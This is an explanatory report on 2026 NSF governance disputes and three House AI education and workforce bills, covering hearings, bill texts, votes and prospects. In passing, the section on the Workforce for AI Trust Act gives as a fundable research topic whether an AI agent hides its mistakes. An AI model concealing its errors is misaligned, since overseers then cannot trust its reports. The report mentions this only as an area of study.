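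On April 25, 2026, Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board. The Board approves major awards, directs NSF's policy and meets in public at least four times a year. The committee had relied on the Board's chair for testimony. As of July 7, 2026, every seat was still empty.

The House Science Committee charter notes the dismissals without comment. A footnote says the administration had issued no official statement, but it cites a May 1 news article whose headline says the administration had explained the firing. Three weeks before the dismissals, NSF had requested $3.1 million for the Board and said the money would help ensure the Board's independence. The law that created NSF says the agency "shall consist of" a Board and a director. NSF also lacked a permanent director, and its chief of staff, Brian Stone, was performing the director's duties.

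### The July 2026 hearing

On July 22, 2026, the committee questioned Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP and the only witness, about the 2027 budget request. Kratsios argued that the government should judge its science spending by the returns, not the amount, and that discovery had slowed even as public funding grew. He also announced $5 billion for AI in science, to come from NSF, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money would pay for research awards, data sets and facilities.

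Republicans generally welcomed this approach, according to Kuo (2026) in *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop*, and many praised the focus on AI, biotechnology, quantum science and manufacturing. Rich McCormick of Georgia asked about the biotechnology workforce and wanted closer ties between universities and industry. Chairman Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, had asked GAO in June 2025 to review how agencies and universities were following research security rules, and a subcommittee held a hearing on those rules in December. The committee's majority had also advanced several bills in June 2026 that support parts of the AI Action Plan.

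Democrats focused on money that Congress had already approved. George Whitesides of California said NSF had awarded 55 percent fewer grants than at the same point in 2024, and that its payments were down 30 percent, to the lowest level in six years. Kratsios responded that the administration needed to make sure grants matched its priorities. Asked about nearly $1 billion in held-up grants, he said he did not know the details, and that NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. An NSF official might have given a more useful answer, but none testified.

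Zoe Lofgren, the ranking member, made the sharpest accusation, citing "multiple credible reports" that the administration was taking up to 30 percent of each NSF research directorate's money to pay for its own priorities. She called this a slush fund and said it would break the funding law Congress had passed in January. The levy would greatly affect AI safety research, because a directorate that lost 30 percent of its budget would have to cut grants that the White House had not singled out.

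Whether such a levy is illegal depends on how firmly the law fixes each directorate's share. Congress usually sets those shares in documents that accompany the law, which generally do not bind an agency as the law's text does. That gives the administration some leeway, but appropriations laws can also restrict how an agency moves money within an account.

Members also argued about who should choose the winning proposals. Rules proposed by the White House budget office would give political appointees, rather than the scientists who review proposals, the final say. Thousands of researchers objected. Kratsios replied that too few grants now aimed at groundbreaking ideas, and that NSF's awards would continue to depend on merit. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, worried that a small, insular group was steering AI policy, including policy on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help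 build more capable successors.

Several members complained that they had no time to prepare. Kratsios had released his report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, only the day before, and NSF based its next plans on it.

### NSF's September plan and Lofgren's objection

On September 10, 2026, Stone published a statement on how NSF would carry out the ideas in Kratsios's report. NSF would match the form of each award to the work, fund a wider range of organizations and support more researchers early in their careers. A new Office of Metascience would test which funding methods succeed, "scaling what works and retiring what does not". Stone argued that private companies and philanthropies had become major funders of science and that AI was changing how researchers organize their work.

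Lofgren responded the next day in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Radical Changes to NSF Initiatives* (2026), questioning whether Stone and Kratsios had the authority to make such changes "without congressional input or authorization". Her staff wrote that the plan would move money from programs Congress had approved to "White House pet projects". Stone's short statement mentions no such transfer and names no program that would lose money, though he referred readers to a longer letter.

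Lofgren's objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. NSF has wide discretion over the kinds of grants it offers, and it started the AI Institutes before any law required them. In response to Kratsios's report, NSF has announced a $100 million program of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, which would give researchers more computing power and data. NSF probably has the power to create a program like this, but taking the money from work that Congress specifically funded would be harder to defend.

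Lofgren promised to conduct oversight of the changes "in the months to come". She would need the Republican majority's support for any subpoena.

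## The AI education and workforce bills, 2024 to 2026

The two parties fought over NSF's budget but largely agreed about AI education. The House Science Committee approved three bills on the subject in September 2024 and new versions of them in June 2026. The NSF AI Education Act covers scholarships, fellowships and research on AI in schools. The LIFT AI Act covers AI literacy for schoolchildren, and the Workforce for AI Trust Act covers training for people who build and evaluate trustworthy AI.

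### From the 2024 markup to the 2026 markup

The committee approved nine bipartisan AI bills on September 11, 2024, including that year's versions of these three, according to Axios. The vote cleared them for consideration by the full House, but Congress did not enact the three bills before its term ended on January 3, 2025. Unfinished bills do not carry over from one Congress to the next, so members had to reintroduce them and the committee had to vote again.

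Vince Fong, a California Republican, introduced the new NSF AI Education Act as H.R. 5351 on September 15, 2025, with Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, as co-leader. The LIFT AI Act followed eleven days later (Bill Sponsor, *LIFT AI Act*, 2025). In March 2026, Senators Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced S. 3957, a longer bill also called the NSF AI Education Act.

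Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, both from California, then tried to combine many House proposals in one package, which PYMNTS identified as the American Leadership in AI Act. Its text includes sections on AI literacy, NSF scholarships and AI centers at community colleges (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). The committee continued with separate bills and approved ten in one markup on June 25, 2026, including ones on shared computing and federal AI standards.

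### What the June 2026 text would let NSF do

At the markup, the committee adopted a substitute amendment from Fong, which replaced the whole text of H.R. 5351. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5351* (2026) would add to the 2020 AI Initiative Act and allow NSF to:

- support scholarships and fellowships of up to five years for undergraduate and graduate students, including those at community colleges;
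- award fellowships of up to one year to teachers, classroom aides and other school staff, and add money to existing awards so that students and faculty can train with companies;
- advertise its AI education programs nationwide;
- fund research on teaching AI from kindergarten to 12th grade, on using it in classrooms and on its effects on learning;
- try out regional groups in which teachers and principals help one another and meet AI researchers.

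Only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents could receive a scholarship or fellowship. The condition covers the whole paragraph of the 2020 act that the bill amends, so it seems to also apply to the existing fellowships for AI faculty. It could matter more for faculty than for students, since universities recruit many AI researchers from abroad.

Nearly all of this is optional. The text uses "may" 18 times and "shall" eight times, and most uses of "shall" set conditions for programs that NSF has already chosen to run, such as who can receive a scholarship. The only new task required of NSF is a public report to Congress on the scholarships and fellowships, with any recommendations for changing the law.

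NSF would have seven years to write that report. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the report would be due at the end of 2033, more than two years after the last fiscal year the bill authorizes. Congress would probably have to decide whether to renew the programs before receiving the report. NSF also "may, as practicable" count the students who received support and assess how many finished their studies, so it could submit a report without either figure.

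The optional wording would give NSF little new power, because the agency already supports students and research on teaching. A law would mainly show that Congress wants this work done, and members could cite it when they question the agency.

### What the committee dropped

Some of the provisions that disappeared in June were stronger. The U.S. House of Representatives' *NSF AI Education Act of 2025* (2025), the text that Fong had introduced in September, and the U.S. Senate's *NSF AI Education Act of 2026* (2026) differ from the substitute in several ways:

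| | House bill, September 2025 | Senate bill, March 2026 | House substitute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student scholarships | Optional, up to five years | Required if funded, up to four years for undergraduates and three for graduates | Optional, up to five years |
| Fields singled out | Teaching AI, manufacturing, agriculture | The same three, plus quantum hybrid computing | None |
| Community college AI centers | Up to eight, required if funded | At least five, required if funded | None |
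| Citizenship or permanent residence | Required | Not required | Required |
| Authorized amount | None | None | $1,055.06 million a year |

The September text would also have required NSF to encourage applications from rural colleges, Tribal colleges and states that receive little research money. It would have offered fellowships for people from industry to teach AI for short periods. The substitute still mentions fellowships for industry professionals but drops the teaching purpose.

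*Fong AI Education Bill Passes Committee* (Office of Rep. Vince Fong, 2026), a press release from the day after the markup, describes the bill as if these parts were still in it. It lists short teaching posts for people from industry and scholarships that emphasize education, manufacturing and agriculture. It also argues that AI education is leaving rural students behind, although the substitute no longer requires outreach to rural colleges.

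The community college centers were the largest provision the committee removed. Under the September text, NSF "shall establish up to eight" of them, subject to appropriations and with no minimum. Every applicant would have had to include a plan for measuring outcomes, and NSF would have had to evaluate the centers' work and publish the results. These were the bill's strictest evidence requirements, and the committee removed them along with the centers. The new centers would have replaced the national centers for AI education that the 2020 act requires, so that older duty remains.

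The Senate bill uses "shall" for most of its programs, but NSF would have to run them only if Congress appropriated enough money or the money was otherwise available. NSF could argue that none of the money in its large accounts was available for AI scholarships. Still, it would be expected to explain why it had not acted, which it would not be if the bill used "may."

The Senate bill would require NSF to publish guidance within two years on introducing and using AI in elementary and secondary schools, in coordination with the Education Department and other agencies. This requirement is not conditional on funding. The bill would also set up prize competitions, including one on how to train at least a million workers in AI by 2030 and one on AI training that does not displace teachers and other workers. The House substitute has no equivalent of the guidance or the competitions.

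### A ceiling unchanged since 2025

The substitute authorizes $1,055,060,000 for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2031, about $5.3 billion in all. The annual amount is the same as the 2020 act set for 2025, the last year it covered. The committee left out 2026 and ended the yearly increases of 5 percent. If those increases had continued, the ceiling would have been about $1.16 billion in 2027 and $1.41 billion in 2031.

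The amount covers all the NSF work in that section of the 2020 act, including AI research, and the bill reserves none of it for education. NSF could therefore spend up to the limit without awarding any new scholarships.

The committee's ceiling is almost $400 million, or 61 percent, above the $655.2 million the president requested for NSF's AI work in 2027. The ceiling is not unrealistic, since NSF's spending plan for 2025 included $965.2 million for AI. But Republicans on the committee could vote for it without directly challenging the president's budget, because it is only a ceiling.

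### The vote and the failed amendments

The committee approved H.R. 5351 by 33 to 0. In the press release, Fong argued that students and workers need access to AI training for the country to lead in AI. Salinas wanted more people to be able to build AI skills, and more research on responsible uses of AI. The bill's endorsers include Code.org, California's community colleges, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI and Google have a commercial interest in the subject because they sell AI products to schools.

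No one voted against the bill, but members disagreed about what belonged in it. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, won a voice vote for workshops to identify gaps in the data and published research on how AI in classrooms affects children, according to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*, a summary of the day's votes. Existing trials leave such gaps because they measure different tools in very different schools. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) reports that in 18 Tennessee middle schools, Khan Academy produced similarly small gains with or without an AI tutor, which students seldom used.

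The workshops would not delay the bill's other programs. NSF could pay for teachers to learn to use AI in class before researchers had filled the gaps, and grants for research on AI in classrooms would also have to emphasize preparing new teachers to use it. One reason to train teachers while the research continues is that many students will use AI whether or not their teachers know how to. But a researcher who has to promote a tool may be less willing to report that it doesn't work.

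Two Democratic amendments failed on recorded votes. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina proposed writing into law ExpandAI, NSF's program to build AI research capacity at minority-serving colleges, so that NSF could not end it on its own. Salinas proposed allowing up to eight community college AI centers, which would have restored a part of the bill she had helped lead. The best argument for the centers is that community colleges train many people who will use AI at work without becoming researchers. But new centers would compete for a STEM education budget that Congress had just cut by a fifth. Both defeats were consistent with the substitute, which had already removed the preferences for particular fields and kinds of college.

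There was also some bargaining behind the lopsided votes. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to withdraw a bill on data centers if she offered an amendment about their effects on nearby communities, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). She did not offer it. Chairman Brian Babin replied that he encourages debate but that members should not assume the committee will take up or adopt every idea they propose. Zoe Lofgren, the ranking member, applauded the passage of all ten bills and promised to keep fighting for Democratic priorities on AI, according to the title of a statement from House Science Committee Democrats.

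### The LIFT AI Act

The LIFT (Literacy in Future Technologies) AI Act would authorize NSF to support AI literacy from kindergarten to 12th grade through age-appropriate learning materials, teacher training and hands-on classroom tools. AI literacy here means the ability to use AI tools sensibly, judge their output and understand their risks. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act* (2026) lists Google, SeedAI and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, as endorsers.

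The LIFT AI Act overlaps with the NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 5351), which also covers teaching materials and teacher training in schools. The two differ mostly in emphasis. H.R. 5351 presents this work as research into what to teach and how, and also supports college students, while the LIFT AI Act covers only schools. If Congress passed both, NSF could probably run one grant program for the shared parts.

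The committee approved it 34 to 1, without amendments. Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, cast the only vote against it and did not explain why, Roll Call reported. FastDemocracy's *NSF AI Education Act of 2025* (2025) lists him as a cosponsor of H.R. 5351, so he probably did not object to NSF supporting AI education in general.

### The Workforce for AI Trust Act

Of the three bills, the Workforce for AI Trust Act, H.R. 9334, is the most closely related to AI safety. The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Workforce for AI Trust Act* (2026) is to help form teams from several disciplines that can develop "safe and trustworthy" AI systems. OpenAI, Google, IBM and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, endorsed the 2024 version, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9215, the Workforce for AI Trust Act*. The new version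 reached the markup only a week after its introduction, and the committee approved it 35 to 0.

The House Science Committee adopted a substitute offered by Lofgren. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9334* (2026) would let NSF pay universities to support graduate students and recent PhDs for up to three years each. Fellows could come from any discipline, including the social sciences and humanities, and would work on designing, training, deploying, evaluating or understanding trustworthy AI. They would have to be citizens, nationals or permanent residents, and show a commitment to a research career that contributes to trustworthy AI, "including in areas of security, safety, reliability".

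That list leaves NSF a wide choice. A computer scientist who studies whether an AI agent hides its mistakes would qualify, and so would a sociologist who studies why hospital staff ignore a reliable diagnostic system. The bill reserves no share of the fellowships for safety. It also sets no separate funding amount for them, so they would have to compete with NSF's other AI work for money.

The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9334, Workforce for AI Trust Act* says the bill "directs" NSF to support the fellowships, but the bill's text again says "may". The bill is firmer about how NSF chooses what to fund. NSF would have to include, "as practicable and appropriate", several disciplines, such as social science, ethics and law, on the panels that review AI research proposals. This could affect far more research than the fellowships would, since it covers any AI proposal that goes to a panel.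 It would also restore a little of the committee's 2020 plan to make applicants describe the risks of their work, although reviewers could raise those risks only after scientists had designed the project.

The second part of the bill would require NIST, the standards agency, to develop a common description of AI jobs and the skills they need, including jobs in testing AI and managing its risks. NIST would then help NSF use that description to choose colleges for an existing scholarship program that trains AI specialists for government work.

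The committee adopted by voice vote a proposal from Emilia Sykes, an Ohio Democrat, to add research on AI's effects on workers and the economy. It also accepted Foushee's amendment to support independent AI testing and evaluation, done by someone other than the system's developer. Independent testing is useful because developers have an interest in good results. But companies control access to their most capable models, and training more independent testers does not give them that access.

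The bill and H.R. 5351 would both insert new text at the same places in the 2020 act, under the same letters. Congress could easily fix this overlap but would have to do so before enacting both.

### Prospects after the 2026 election

As of early December 2026, the last known action on each of the three House bills was the committee's June vote. The full House had little time to consider them in the fall. It went home early in September and was not due back until after the November elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*).

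The House could pass the bills most quickly through its procedure for uncontroversial legislation, which allows little debate and requires a two-thirds majority. The committee votes suggest that all three bills could get that majority. The Senate would then have to accept the House text or negotiate. Agreement would be harder on the NSF AI Education Act because the House and Senate versions differ so much. Leaders could also attach the bills to a larger measure, as they did with the AI Initiative Act in 2020.

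If none of this happens before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bills will lapse as they did two years earlier. Members could reintroduce the same texts the next day, but the bills would get new numbers and the committee would normally vote on them again.

Control of the committee will then pass to Democrats, who won both chambers on November 3, 2026. Lofgren said the next morning that she would seek the chair (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026). Before the election, Daniel (2026) described her as "poised to become chair" in *Democrats Outline Priorities for Next Congress’ House Science Committee*. She needs the support of House Democrats, who choose their own committee chairs.

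Lofgren put oversight of the Trump administration first in her announcement. She promised "responsible regulations for AI" but did not mention AI education, the three bills or the AI Institutes. In November she told more than 30 companies, individuals and agencies to preserve their records, according to House Science Committee Democrats. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) notes that the new majority will be able to subpoena such records and compel testimony. *A New Top Priority for House Democrats?* (Curwood and Doering, 2026) lists climate science and the Environmental Protection Agency among the subjects the committee will take up in January.

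The education bills will therefore have to compete for the committee's time. The Workforce for AI Trust Act probably has the best chance of an early markup, because Lofgren offered its latest text. Democrats could also bring back the community college centers and ExpandAI, though any bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
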